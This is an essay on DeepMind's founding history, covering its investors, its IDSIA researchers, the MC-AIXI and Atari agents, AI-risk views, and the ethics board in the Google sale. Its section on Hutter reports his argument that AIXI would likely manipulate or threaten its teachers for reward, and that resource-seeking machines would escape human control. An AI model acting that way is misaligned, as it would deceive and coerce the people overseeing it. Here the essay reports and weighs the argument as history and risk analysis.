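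Musk's motive for investing is harder to classify. He and Hassabis met through Thiel, who had invested in both of their companies. In Mallaby's account, Musk claimed that SpaceX was the most important project in the world, because if anything went wrong on Earth people could go to Mars. Hassabis answered that his AI could build its own rocket and follow them there. After a long silence, Musk decided that he wanted to do AI too. He bought a small stake, though the sources do not date the purchase. The conversation suggests that the danger got his attention, but Mallaby attributes his later attempt to buy the whole company to a desire to be the dominant industrialist of the century, and both motives may have been real. This is also one of the few stories in which a DeepMind founder raises the danger of AI with an investor, and the warning helped attract his investment.

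Founders Fund was supposed to lead the third round, which had a $65 million target, but its partners decided DeepMind had no product and no prospect of one. According to the LessWrong review, Thiel had concluded by late 2012 that the company was too expensive and no longer contrarian enough. The reviewer finds it bizarre that anyone considered AGI too mainstream in 2012. The tianpan.co summary seems to place the funding crisis a year later, but that leaves little time before the sale, which Hassabis spent much of 2013 negotiating.

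Solina Chau of Horizons Ventures, which invests for the Hong Kong billionaire Li Ka-shing, saved the company. The founders had offered her $2.5 million of the round, and she put in more than five times as much. She had met Hassabis in 2012 and liked the science. There is no sign that she was thinking about safety. Nearly all the money whose source is known therefore came from people who wanted AGI sooner, found the research exciting or hoped for a return.

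### Did people worried about AI start the race?

Critics of the safety movement consider it ironic that the first major AGI lab found its funding at the conference of the Singularity Institute, which existed to prevent a disaster from superintelligence. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI, partly by helping DeepMind get funding. The Millicosm review describes DeepMind's founders as the team that "would inaugurate the AI race".

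The case rests on a chain of events that began when Yudkowsky introduced the founders to Thiel. Hassabis met Musk through Thiel, and Musk boasted about his stake in DeepMind to Larry Page, one of Google's founders, which drew Google's attention to the company. When Google bought it, Musk was angry that DeepMind had rejected his offer, and in 2015 he and Altman helped to found OpenAI as a rival. At several points, rich and competitive people who heard how dangerous AI could be also learned how powerful it could be.

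The usual reply is that somebody else would have done it, and Legg said much the same to Patel about DeepMind's own contribution. For the technology, there is good evidence of this. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton's group at the University of Toronto built AlexNet, a neural network that recognised objects in photographs far better than earlier programs, and it owed nothing to the Singularity Institute. Companies began to compete for researchers soon afterwards. Page's father had worked on neural networks in the 1960s, and Page had said early in his career that he built Google to found an AI company.

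The reply is weaker when applied to the race for AGI. If Mallaby is right that DeepMind had no other investor in 2010, the company might never have started without the introduction to Thiel. Other technology companies did not necessarily share its goal. When Hassabis visited Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, in 2013, he tested Zuckerberg by mentioning virtual reality and 3D printing, and found him just as excited about those as about AI. Without DeepMind, companies might have spent several more years using neural networks to improve their products before anyone with a large budget set out to build a general intelligence. This is a guess, and a delay of a few years might not have changed much, but it is about as much time as people who wanted longer for safety research were hoping to gain.

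A different defence is that if someone is going to build AGI, it had better be someone who worries about it. This follows from the position Legg took against Yudkowsky in 2008, and starting a lab was a sensible way to act on it. The argument works best if the careful lab stays ahead and controls its own decisions. But each new lab can use the same argument against the one before, as OpenAI's founders did when they presented themselves as the virtuous alternative to Google, and this tends to produce a race.

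The LessWrong reviewer says Mallaby leans towards the view that a race was inevitable, but rejects the idea that competition with China made it almost impossible to restrain competition within the United States. The reviewer argues that countries more hostile to each other than the United States and China have agreed to limit nuclear weapons, and that Altman and Musk had reasons for starting OpenAI that had nothing to do with China. Nuclear treaties are an imperfect comparison, because inspectors can look for enriched uranium more easily than for a promising algorithm. The reviewer's objection is fair when applied to the later race between large companies, which need enormous data centres. But in 2010 DeepMind was a handful of people with no serious competitors to make an agreement with.

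## Lugano researchers and ideas in DeepMind's early research

Two of the first four people at DeepMind, Legg and Daan Wierstra, came from IDSIA. IDSIA's *Google acquires the AI company DeepMind* describes Wierstra as the company's fourth member. In Lugano, Wierstra and another young researcher, Tom Schaul, had belonged to a reading group that went through most of Legg's thesis looking for typos and unclear passages. Legg also thanked Alex Graves and Laurent Orseau, among other colleagues, for helping his research. Wierstra, Schaul, Graves and Orseau all later worked at DeepMind, and eventually Hutter did too.

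### Who came, and when

Wierstra was DeepMind's fourth member, so he must have joined in 2010 or soon after. Graves joined later. He did his doctorate at IDSIA under Schmidhuber and then, according to DeepAI's *Alex Graves*, worked as a postdoc in Munich and with Geoffrey Hinton in Toronto. He specialised in recurrent networks that recognise handwriting and speech, and in 2009 one of them became the first recurrent network to win pattern recognition contests. He was still publishing with Hinton in 2013 but was at DeepMind by that December. There he worked on the Atari agent and later on the neural Turing machine, a network that learns to read from and write to an external memory. Schaul still gave IDSIA as his address in September 2011 and had joined DeepMind by January 2014, when Google bought it.

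These three specialised in machine learning, mostly with neural networks. Except for Legg, the people who had worked on universal AI generally joined later. Joel Veness, an Australian who built MC-AIXI with Hutter and others during his doctorate in Sydney, was at DeepMind by early 2015. Orseau had joined by 2016. Three of Hutter's doctoral students from Canberra, Jan Leike, Tor Lattimore and Tom Everitt, followed between 2016 and 2018, and Hutter joined in 2019. Orseau, Leike and Everitt all wrote safety papers at DeepMind.

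### Schmidhuber's claims

Legg's thesis names Hutter as supervisor and Schmidhuber as a committee member. IDSIA describes Legg as a doctoral student in Schmidhuber's group. This is defensible because Hutter had been Schmidhuber's postdoc, according to Chessprogramming wiki's *Jürgen Schmidhuber*, so Hutter's students worked in Schmidhuber's laboratory. *Shane Legg is among the TIME 100 most influential people in AI* (2023), from the University of Lugano (now USI), goes further and states that Legg earned his doctorate "with Professor Schmidhuber".

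Schmidhuber has often said that his laboratory supplied two of DeepMind's first four members and its first people with doctorates in AI. Both claims are true. Hassabis's doctorate was in neuroscience and Suleyman had none. But the laboratory's share of DeepMind's researchers soon shrank. USI's *Google acquires artificial intelligence start-up for 500 million dollars* names Graves, Wierstra and Schaul as the members besides Legg who came from Schmidhuber's group. Four people would have been less than a tenth of the fifty or so researchers DeepMind had in 2013.

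Schmidhuber has also disputed DeepMind's claim to scientific priority. Its researchers called their 2013 Atari agent the first deep learning model to learn control directly from high-dimensional input by reinforcement learning. Schmidhuber objected that earlier that year his group had produced a network that drove a car in a racing game from raw video. The group found the network's weights by artificial evolution, which compares whole networks by their final scores, so whether his objection holds depends on whether this method counts as reinforcement learning. Martin Riedmiller, one of DeepMind's co-authors, had also controlled simple devices from camera images before 2013, but in two stages, with one network to compress the images and a separate procedure to learn from the result.

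### How MC-AIXI works

AIXI weighs every program that could explain its history and searches every possible future, and no computer can do either. In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009) replaced both steps with methods that run on a workstation, and called the result the first computationally feasible approximation to AIXI.

The first part is learning. MC-AIXI exchanges strings of bits with its environment and predicts the next bit it will receive from the most recent ones. It does this with suffix trees. A suffix tree asks first about the latest bit, then about the one before, and so on until it reaches the end of a branch. There the agent keeps a count of what came next on earlier occasions. If a ones and b zeros have followed, the probability of another one is

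(a + ½) / (a + b + 1)

After three ones and no zeros, this is 3.5/4, or 87.5%.

A small tree learns quickly but misses longer patterns, and a large tree needs much more data. MC-AIXI therefore uses all trees up to a maximum depth at once. There are 458,330 possible trees that look back at most five bits, and in most of the experiments the agent could look back 96. A technique from data compression, context tree weighting, makes this manageable. It gives each tree the weight 2^(−Γ), where Γ is the number of bits needed to describe the tree's shape. The agent never has to list the trees, because the whole mixture follows from one rule applied at every node above the maximum depth:

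P(node) = ½ · P(the tree stops here) + ½ · P(branch 0) · P(branch 1)

Each P is the probability that its part of the tree assigned to the bits seen so far. A new bit affects only the nodes along one path, so the agent updates about a hundred numbers instead of an astronomical number of trees.

The weights have the same form as in Solomonoff induction, but use tree size instead of program length. Using trees instead of programs is a severe restriction. A short program can print the digits of π, but as far as anyone knows, no tree that looks only at the last 96 bits can predict them better than chance.

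The second part is planning. In the Pac-Man experiment, the agent had four possible moves and the environment 2²⁴ possible replies. A complete search four moves ahead would have to consider

(4 · 2²⁴)⁴ = 2¹⁰⁴ ≈ 2 × 10³¹

futures. MC-AIXI samples a few hundred instead, using Monte Carlo tree search, a method that had already worked well in programs for the board game Go. In each simulation the agent tries a move, draws a reply at random from its own model, updates the model as if the reply had been real, and continues to the end of its planning horizon. Over many simulations it concentrates on moves that have paid well so far, but still sometimes tests those it has rarely tried. Then it makes the best move and restores the model to what it was before the search.

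### What MC-AIXI learned

Veness and colleagues tested the agent on nine problems. One of them, Tiger, shows what planning with a learned model can do. A tiger is behind one of two doors and a pot of gold behind the other. Opening the wrong door costs 100 points and opening the right one earns 10. The agent can also pay 1 point to listen, which reveals the tiger's position correctly 85% of the time. Opening a door at random is worth −45 points on average. After listening once it is worth

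0.85 · 10 − 0.15 · 100 = −6.5

After two matching reports, the chance of being right is 0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²), or about 97%, and opening the door has an expected reward of about +6.7. A good player therefore listens at least twice. MC-AIXI learned to play Tiger nearly optimally without knowing the rules, although it needed 25,000 cycles of experience and more than ten seconds of search per move.

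MC-AIXI also reached near-optimal play in small mazes, a three-card version of poker, rock-paper-scissors against an opponent with a predictable habit, and tic-tac-toe against an opponent who moved at random. Learning tic-tac-toe took half a million cycles, or roughly 100,000 games. Where the researchers could compare them, MC-AIXI did at least as well as two earlier general-purpose learners.

The largest problem was a version of Pac-Man in a 17-by-17 maze with four ghosts and about 10⁶⁰ possible states. The agent learned to avoid walls, look for food and run from ghosts. It did not learn to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill, and it sometimes behaved erratically in long corridors. On each move it received 16 bits of information chosen by the experimenters, rather than a view of the maze. These bits described the neighbouring walls, any ghosts or food in a straight line, how near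 the closest food was, and whether a power pill was active.

Wood reports that in October 2009 Legg told his London audience that MC-AIXI was being taught checkers and that chess would be next. Neither game is among the nine problems in the December 2010 version of the MC-AIXI paper. Veness and colleagues were optimistic that more computing power would improve the agent, but wrote that it was unrealistic to expect the agent to cope with real-world images or sound. Learning from a television screen instead of 16 hand-picked bits required a different learning method.

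### The Atari agent

In December 2013, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, described a program that learned from the picture on the screen to play seven Atari 2600 games, home video games from around 1980. The paper's seven authors included Wierstra, Graves and David Silver, who had helped build MC-AIXI.

The agent uses Q-learning, a method from the late 1980s. Q(s, a) stands for the total future reward that the agent can expect if it takes action a in situation s and then plays as well as possible. Suppose it takes the action, gets reward r and ends up in situation s′. Its estimate should then have been

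r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

where the maximum is over the next actions a′ and γ discounts later rewards. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 now and a best estimate of 10 for the next situation give a target of 10. The agent moves its old estimate towards this target.

No table could hold an estimate for every possible screen, so a neural network calculates the estimates. It takes the last four frames as input, because one frame does not show which way a ball is moving, and each frame is reduced to 84 by 84 grey pixels. Two convolutional layers, which detect the same small patterns all over the image, feed a layer of 256 units. The network then outputs one estimate for each joystick action. After each move, the program adjusts the network's weights to reduce the squared difference between estimates and targets.

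Earlier researchers had found that this combination could become unstable. Successive frames are nearly identical, so the network learns too much from the current situation. The agent's choices also determine its data, so if moving left looks best, it soon sees only what happens on the left. Mnih and colleagues addressed both problems with experience replay, in which the program stores the last million frames and trains on small random batches of them, so old and new experience mix. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* reports that the program performed much worse when researchers turned replay off.

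The network design and settings were the same for all seven games, except that the agent chose an action on every third frame in Space Invaders and on every fourth frame in the others. The lasers in Space Invaders blink, and at the four-frame interval they became invisible. During training, the researchers counted every gain as +1 and every loss as −1, however many points the game awarded. This made learning easier, but the agent was then maximising how often it scored rather than its score.

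In the following table, "earlier learner" is the better of two previous reinforcement learning methods, and the human is an expert who had practiced each game for about two hours. The last column uses the formula that DeepMind adopted in 2015, 100 × (agent − random) / (human − random), so 0% is random play and 100% is the human's score.

| Game | Random play | Earlier learner | DeepMind's agent | Human | Agent relative to human |
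|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.2 | 6 | 168 | 31 | 560% |
| Pong | −20.4 | −17 | 20 | −3 | 232% |
| Enduro | 0 | 159 | 470 | 368 | 128% |
| Beam Rider | 354 | 1,743 | 4,092 | 7,456 | 53% |
| Space Invaders | 179 | 271 | 581 | 3,690 | 11% |
| Q*bert | 157 | 960 | 1,952 | 18,900 | 10% |
| Seaquest | 110 | 723 | 1,705 | 28,010 | 6% |

The agent beat the earlier learners on every game. In their abstract, Mnih and colleagues claimed wins on only six of the seven games because a method that evolved networks scored higher in a single game of Space Invaders. They attributed the agent's three weakest results to the need for long-term strategies.

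*Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2015) extended the work to 49 games, with Veness, Legg and Hassabis joining as co-authors. The agent beat the best earlier learners on 43 games and reached at least 75% of a professional tester's score on 29. It had about 38 days of play on each game, compared with two hours for the tester. On Montezuma's Revenge, where the player must make a long series of correct moves before scoring, it did no better than chance.

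### Comparing the two agents

MC-AIXI and the Atari agent start from the same problem. Each receives observations and rewards from an unknown environment, has no built-in rules or strategy, and tries to collect as much reward as possible. In each case one design has to serve for many environments. But the two solve the problem in quite different ways:

| | MC-AIXI | Atari agent |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | A few bits chosen by the experimenters | Pixels from the screen |
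| What it learns | A model that predicts observations and rewards | The value of each action |
| How it chooses | Simulates possible futures with the model | Takes the action with the highest value |
| Treatment of simplicity | Gives smaller trees more weight | No explicit preference |

AIXI's defining features are its universal mixture of explanations and its search through possible futures. The Atari agent has neither, and it never predicts the next screen. The general AI Hassabis had in mind would have a model of the world, so the Atari agent is also further from it than MC-AIXI is.

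Most of the agent's parts clearly came from elsewhere. Convolutional networks came from computer vision, and the program used the Toronto group's code for running them on graphics chips. Volodymyr Mnih, the lead author, had finished his doctorate in Toronto in 2013. Experience replay came from a 1993 thesis on robots. In 2015, DeepMind's researchers compared it to the way the hippocampus replays recent experiences during rest. Hassabis had talked about replay during sleep in his 2010 lecture, so neuroscience may well have encouraged them to try it, but in 2013 they cited only the robotics thesis. None of the 26 works in the 2013 reference list is by Legg or Hutter, although Veness co-wrote four of them.

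Universal AI may have influenced DeepMind's choice of problem. In 2013, while most other companies with strong neural network teams worked on photographs or speech, DeepMind worked on a single agent that would learn many tasks from reward alone, in line with Legg's definition of intelligence. This choice can't be credited to Lugano alone, because reinforcement learning researchers had described agents and environments in those terms for decades, and Hassabis had made games before he met Legg.

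### Atari as a test of general intelligence

The Atari games became a research tool in Canada, where a University of Alberta group including Veness built software that lets a program play hundreds of them. The group presented the software in *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012) as a way to evaluate "general, domain-independent agents".

Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber, who had all worked in Lugano, had a similar idea. In *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011), they proposed making Legg and Hutter's intelligence measure, which cannot be computed, usable by testing agents only on games. They suggested replacing Kolmogorov complexity with the length of a game's description plus the logarithm of its running time, so that doubling the running time counts as much as one extra bit of description. The tester would then draw games at random, simpler ones more often, and average the results.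 In the same month, Legg and Veness published *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), in which they used short random programs as environments. Legg was still working on the measure a year after founding DeepMind, though the company's best-known research used Atari.

The Atari suite resembles Legg and Hutter's measure in testing one design across many environments. Both also start the agent afresh in each environment, although critics sometimes object that DeepMind's training of a new network for each game did not produce one general agent. But the measure counts all the reward an agent collects, including while it learns, so it would heavily penalise 38 days of practice. Schaul and colleagues wanted to disregard rewards from the learning phase, so they would have allowed this practice.

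Another difference is that the universal measure gives simple environments more weight. The Atari games have no such weights, so the overall result depends heavily on how one combines the scores. For the seven games of 2013, the agent looks superhuman by its mean score, which is 143% of the human's level mainly because of Breakout, but its median score is 53%.

The suite is also far narrower than "a wide range of environments". Designers made every game to suit human eyes, reflexes and patience. DeepMind's researchers chose the agent's settings by trying them on five of the games, so those five were not entirely new to the method. The original games contain no randomness, so a program can do well by finding one successful sequence of moves and repeating it. Machado and colleagues found that research groups evaluated their agents so differently that results were hard to compare, and recommended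 adding some randomness to the controls.

In 2020, a DeepMind agent called Agent57 beat the human benchmark on all 57 Atari games in the standard set. *Learning to Play* (2026) attributes this to a meta-controller, a second learner that adjusts how the agent learns in each game. Atari was useful for measuring progress in learning from pixels, but it was a poor test of general intelligence, since few people would call Agent57 generally intelligent.

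### Hutter on superintelligence

In February 2012 Hutter published *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012), an article about superintelligence that responded to the philosopher David Chalmers. He thought that this century might see a technological explosion that deserved to be called a singularity, and he distinguished two kinds. In an inward explosion, a fixed amount of matter becomes ever more efficient computers, and people outside see something they cannot understand but can survive. In an outward explosion, which he called "a threat to outsiders", computers take over more and more matter. People would have to compete with them for resources, would lose, and could only flee until flight became impossible.

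Hutter also gave a reason to expect conflict, which Legg had not done in his thesis. He wrote that people could choose the goals of the first superintelligent machines, but that "ultimately we will lose control" because those machines would build others. Machines with the goal of acquiring resources would get more of them and spread, so most machines would soon have that goal, whatever the goals of their ancestors. They would refrain from hostility only when doing so served their own interests.

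Yudkowsky worried about a different danger, a single machine with the wrong goal. If Hutter is right, giving the first machine a good goal is not enough, because competition among its successors will gradually eliminate that goal. The weak point of this argument is its assumption that many machines will compete and that their goals will vary. Hutter allowed that a world government or a single dominant mind could prevent this, and it might also not happen if machines could copy their goals exactly and police each other. He set these possibilities aside for most of the article.

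Hutter also asked whether AIXI would manipulate or threaten its teachers to get more reward, and answered, "Likely yes." He thought it probably would not take drugs, in the sense of tampering with its reward, because it would then die early and lose the rewards of a long life. But a machine that could secure both its reward signal and its own survival would not face that trade-off. On these questions, Hutter cited work by Orseau and Mark Ring on agents that can modify themselves or deceive their own senses.

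Hutter left open whether any of these futures was desirable and did not go on to call for safety research. He wondered how much choice people had, since preventing AGI research would be at least as hard politically as agreeing on climate policy, and the point of no return might already have passed. He included friendly AI in a list of things people might want to survive, then said the question was beyond the article's scope.

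Hutter later became more involved in safety and wrote *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) with Everitt and Gary Lea. They treat self-improvement as a goal that almost any AGI would have, and set out objections to an intelligence explosion, such as diminishing returns.

### Schmidhuber on superintelligence

Schmidhuber expected superintelligence long before most of his colleagues did. According to CERN's *Schmidhuber, Jürgen*, his main aim since about age 15 has been to build a self-improving AI smarter than himself and then retire. He thinks people could use such an AI to solve every other problem, which is why he called AI "the ultimate science" in Deutsche Telekom's *Video-Interview with Prof. Jürgen Schmidhuber, often described as the father of AI*. DeepMind's mission reflected much the same ambition.

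In June 2011, the blogger XiXiDu asked Jürgen Schmidhuber how likely it was that badly made AI would wipe people out (*Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, 2011). "Low for the next few months," Schmidhuber answered. But he thought it highly probable that at some point in the next few decades a roughly human-level AI would improve itself to a massively superhuman level within hours or days, because some of his laboratory's work seemed "almost there". He also thought attempts to make all AIs provably friendly were doomed, because once somebody published a working design, people would give it all sorts of goals, and competition would decide which goals survived.

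These beliefs are alarming, but they did not worry Schmidhuber. In remarks collected on organism.earth's *All quotes from Jürgen Schmidhuber’s*, he predicts that AIs will spread through the galaxy and beyond, where humans cannot follow, and compares the change to the origin of life. When Hinton and other pioneers of neural networks began to warn about AI in 2023, Schmidhuber replied that such fears were misplaced, and his view of the danger has changed much less than theirs or Hutter's.

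### A worry or a research programme?

IDSIA was one of the few places in the 2000s where a doctoral student could talk about superintelligence without embarrassment. Its two leading theorists, Hutter and Schmidhuber, both expected machines to surpass people. Both later argued, Hutter in an article and Schmidhuber in an interview, that humans would be unlikely to control the outcome. Legg could have picked up that idea at IDSIA, but the article and the interview both came after DeepMind's founding, so they are poor evidence of what either man told him before 2008. Neither man drew Legg's conclusion that people should start working on safety early, and most of the writers Legg cited on the subject had no connection to Lugano.

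The research programme is much easier to trace to Lugano. Legg brought the goal of a single general agent, and IDSIA's neural network researchers brought some of the skills to build it. If concern about machine superintelligence also came to London from Lugano, Legg probably brought it. Wierstra and Schaul read his thesis for him in 2008, so they may have been among the first people to see his warning, years before they joined DeepMind.

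## Statements and commitments on AI risk, 2011–2015

In 2010 Legg co-founded DeepMind to build AI, but he continued to warn about its risks. In 2011 he answered eight questions by email for the blogger XiXiDu, who was asking AI researchers about the risks and posting their replies on LessWrong. XiXiDu introduced him as a computer scientist who had worked with Hutter on AIXI, and did not mention DeepMind.

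### The 2011 interview

XiXiDu first asked when human-level AI would arrive, and Legg repeated his estimate of even odds by 2028. XiXiDu also asked how likely badly made AI was to wipe out humanity. Legg answered that humans would probably die out eventually and that technology would likely play a part, but that a great deal depended on when this happened. He put the chance of extinction within a year of something like human-level AI at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and added that he did not think anybody had a good estimate.

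Legg's range of 5% to 50% barely answers the question, but even 5% is very high. With seven billion people alive in 2011, a 5% chance of extinction means 350 million expected deaths. The question was about badly made AI, so Legg's estimate for AI in general may have been lower. For example, if half of all first attempts were badly made and the rest were harmless, his range would become 2.5% to 25%.

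Legg thought prolonged suffering quite unlikely. If a superintelligent machine decided to get rid of people, he thought it would do so "pretty efficiently", and he did not expect anyone to design a machine to make people suffer. One reader replied that extinction was unlikely too, because a superintelligence would have reasons to keep some humans, if only to learn what intelligent species elsewhere might be like. The reader expected those humans to make up a tiny fraction of one per cent of the world's thinking beings.

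XiXiDu also asked for the probability that a human-level machine would make itself massively superhuman within hours, within days or within five years. Legg gave no figures. He expected the people who understood the first such system to scale it up well past the human level, and thought it would probably start to improve itself only then. After that, progress "could be very fast, could be impossible", because even a theoretically perfect algorithm might gain less and less from extra computing power. Schmidhuber was far more confident that the jump would be sudden. Legg's expected order of events is somewhat reassuring, since people would have a chance to examine the system before it began to change itself.

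One question was about the Singularity Institute's central idea, that researchers should find out how to make AI provably friendly before they try to build it, though none of the questions named the institute. Legg called this a chicken-and-egg problem. Researchers did not agree on what intelligence was or how to measure it, and did not know how a human-level AI would work, so he did not see how they could make one safe. He thought they could usefully settle some theoretical issues in advance, but that abstract analysis without a concrete understanding of AGI would be "very shaky". He had told Yudkowsky much the same in 2008.

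A reader objected that understanding AGI is different from building it, so researchers could describe a range of possible designs and check that the whole range is safe before trying any of them. That would work if someone could describe the right range beforehand. But engineers built powerful neural networks long before anyone could explain what the networks had learned.

Asked how much more money work on the risks needed, Legg answered "Much more," but did not say whether any of it should go to the Singularity Institute. He thought that money alone would not help much and might even make things worse. He saw the main obstacle as cultural, and thought the serious study of the risks would remain fringe until people began to expect human-level AI within their lifetimes.

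Legg called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered pathogen a close second, though he admitted he knew little about pathogens. He thought awareness of AI risk was too low, but that raising it could backfire. By the time mainstream researchers began to worry, he thought, large companies and governments might "secretly panic" and start an arms race. This belief gave him a reason to say little in public, and he said little for the next few years. A Business Insider profile from January 2017, carried in NZEdge's *In the Head of AI Scientist Shane Legg*, describes him as "somewhat of an unknown entity" who gave far fewer talks and quotes than his co-founders. For his views on extinction, the profile relies on the interview from 2011.

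Finally, XiXiDu asked what milestone would put human-level AI within five years. Legg suggested a machine that could learn a very wide range of games from raw input and transfer its understanding between them. By early 2015 DeepMind's Atari agent had achieved much of this, although it learned each game from scratch. Legg's company was therefore working towards his own milestone for the technology he considered the greatest danger of the century. He did not discuss this in the interview, but it fits the position he had taken against Yudkowsky in 2008.

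### Warnings to job applicants

Legg was more outspoken inside the company, where he raised AGI and its risks with job applicants. Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, told TIME that conversations with him had led her to worry about her children's future. She joined in 2018, so her account is about a later period, and Legg did not say when he had raised the subject with applicants.

Legg said he was testing for open-mindedness. He wanted to see how comfortable people were thinking beyond the state of the art, which he considered important in a researcher. An applicant could pass by being excited about AGI, with no interest in safety. The conversations may even have filtered out some cautious people, since anyone who found the danger real and unacceptable had a good reason to turn down the job.

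Legg risked losing good candidates by talking about catastrophe in job interviews, because DeepMind was competing for a small number of specialists and most AI researchers dismissed his timetable. He would hardly have taken that risk, particularly in private, if his interest in the subject had been for show.

### What Hassabis and Suleyman said

Legg's two co-founders said very little on record about AI risk before 2014. One exception is Hassabis's remark to Musk about an AI that could follow people to Mars, but it comes from later recollections. They made most of their dated statements after the sale to Google, when reporters had begun to ask about an ethics board that was part of the deal.

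In 2014 Hassabis told MIT Technology Review that people at Google needed "to be cognizant of" the possible downsides of advanced AI. Then he laughed and said, "We're still playing Atari games currently," in the passage that 9to5Google quotes, and added that the company was only on the first rungs of the ladder.

The following year, the three founders wrote a joint statement for Edge, a website that publishes scientists' and writers' answers to an annual question. In *General Purpose Learning Machines*, Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman (2015) wrote that they had for years been "standing up for the idea" that AI safety and ethics deserved serious thought. They also wanted to calm people down. Some observers had begun to predict that human-level AI might be just around the corner, and the founders replied, "It's not." They expected the remaining problems to take "a generation of talented researchers",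 giving the field some time to address "the many subtle safety and ethical questions".

A generation usually means 20 to 30 years, but Legg's own median estimate at the time was 2028, only 13 years away. The two can be reconciled, since 13 years is not just around the corner and "generation" is a loose term. Still, the joint statement would have left readers much less worried than the 2011 interview. The claim to years of advocacy is also hard to check except in Legg's case, because his posts, thesis and talks are dated.

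Suleyman disagreed with Legg more openly. In a 2015 talk he showed slides of impending natural disasters and told his audience that those were what people should worry about. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Business Insider's *Google: The artificial intelligence we're working on won't destroy humanity*, he then said that existential risk had "become a real distraction from the core ethics and safety issues" and that AI would be a tool that people control and whose capabilities they limit, like a washing machine or a tractor. He introduced this as "our perspective", so he was presenting it as the company's position. Four years earlier, Legg had ranked AI first among the century's risks.

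Suleyman probably believed this all along, rather than saying it for tactical reasons, as a spokesman for a company in the news might. He was still saying it in 2023, when he no longer worked for DeepMind and had just published a book about the dangers of new technology. In *AI’s existential threat is a ‘completely bonkers distraction’*, Confino (2023) reports that he thought there were "like 101 more practical issues" to talk about.

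Suleyman's safety concerns were about social harms and who controls a technology, while Legg's were about a machine that its makers could not control. Hassabis later spoke about both. In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, Perrigo (2025) asked him for the worst case, and he said he worried that "bad actors" would misuse AI and that people would fail to stay in charge of increasingly autonomous systems. He thought the size of the second risk was unknown because very capable researchers disagreed about it, which is close to Legg's answer in 2011.

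This difference matters for the sale to Google because Suleyman could have wanted an ethics board and a ban on military use without worrying about superintelligence.

### The terms of the sale

In January 2014, Google announced that it was buying DeepMind but did not mention an ethics board. The public learned of the board through a leak to the technology news site The Information, which reported it on 26 January in *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board* (Efrati, 2014). SlashGear's *Google's acquisition of AI startup DeepMind reportedly leads to ethics board plans* attributes the news to two people familiar with the deal and adds that DeepMind had pushed for the board. Senior people at DeepMind later confirmed that the board existed.

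Five years after the sale, Hodson reported that it had involved a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement. According to a person familiar with the transaction, senior barristers in London drafted the agreement, and both companies signed it in the year before the acquisition. It gave a panel called the Ethics Board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever that might exist. Another source told Hodson that all three founders sat on the board.

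Perrigo writes that Hassabis also got Google to pledge never to use DeepMind's AI for military or weapons purposes. When Perrigo said to Hassabis that this pledge was in a contract signed in 2014, Hassabis did not dispute it.

| Term | Who reported it | Is the text public? | Founder credited with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics and safety board | Efrati; DeepMind later confirmed it | No | Suleyman pressed hardest, in Mallaby's account |
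| Board's control of AGI technology | Hodson, from anonymous sources | No | None by name |
| No military or weapons use | Perrigo | No | Hassabis |

Nobody outside the two companies can check the wording of these terms, and accounts of the board's purpose differ. SlashGear reported that the board would decide what Google could do with DeepMind's technology. Jaan Tallinn, the investor, told The Guardian in *Whatever happened to the DeepMind AI ethics board Google promised?* that it was a neutral board "to oversee and consult DeepMind's future operations", which would make DeepMind the party under supervision. In Hodson's account, the board holds the AGI technology itself, which lets DeepMind keep control of its most dangerous work.

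A board that included all three founders could have restrained Google, but it would have been a poor check on the founders themselves. Hodson describes the agreement as part of Hassabis's long effort to protect the company's independence, and an entrepreneur with no interest in safety might have wanted the same clause. As Hodson describes it, the board's control also covers only AGI, so somebody has to decide when a system counts as AGI. Until then, Google could use whatever DeepMind produced, subject to the military pledge. DeepMind was useful to Google during that period, helping to cool its data centres and later building its language models.

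Even so, the arrangement was unusual. Bostrom told The Guardian that he could not think of another small company that had sold itself to a large one and set up a mechanism to make sure the buyer used its inventions safely and ethically.

### What the founders gave up

Sacrifices are better evidence of the founders' concern about AI risk than statements, which are easy to make. Legg sacrificed nothing by giving the interview, because he had already published more alarming views and the readers of LessWrong mostly agreed with him. The Edge statement also required no sacrifice, and it probably helped a company that wanted people to see it as responsible. The warnings to applicants may have deterred a few people from joining DeepMind.

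The sale to Google is the strongest candidate for a real sacrifice. Tallinn said that Google's offer "wasn't the best one on the table in pure financial terms", and that DeepMind accepted it partly because Google promised to set up the board, though he added that he did not know the details of the negotiations. Facebook had offered more. Hodson estimates that Hassabis's shares were worth about £100 million at Google's price, so an offer 10% higher would have earned him about £10 million more.

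But the founders got more than an ethics board for that money. In Mallaby's account, Hassabis chose Google mainly because it could credibly promise enough computing power, and he turned Facebook down because Zuckerberg had seemed no more excited about AI than about other technologies. He was also tired of raising funds. Any of these reasons alone could have justified a lower price, and Tallinn's "partly" is consistent with all of them. The military pledge may have been more clearly a sacrifice, since it closed off a market without giving the founders more control, but DeepMind had no products to sell to an army in 2014.

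Google also gave up little, since the technology it promised to share control of did not exist and most researchers in the field thought it was decades away.

All of these acts also came after the founding. The earliest reported contractual commitment to safety dates from 2013 or 2014. It is evidence that at least two of the founders cared by then about how Google would use their work, but not that their concern predated the company. The best evidence of earlier concern is still what Legg wrote and said between 2006 and 2009. There is no comparable evidence from before 2010 for Hassabis and Suleyman.

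### The board's meeting at SpaceX

In Mallaby's account, the safety board met once, in August 2015, at the headquarters of Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. Hassabis had invited Musk and Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn. The members listened to DeepMind's plans but reached no agreement. In December, Musk and Altman announced OpenAI, with Hoffman among its backers. Hassabis was furious because he believed that Musk and Hoffman had accepted his invitation and then used what they heard to set up a competitor.

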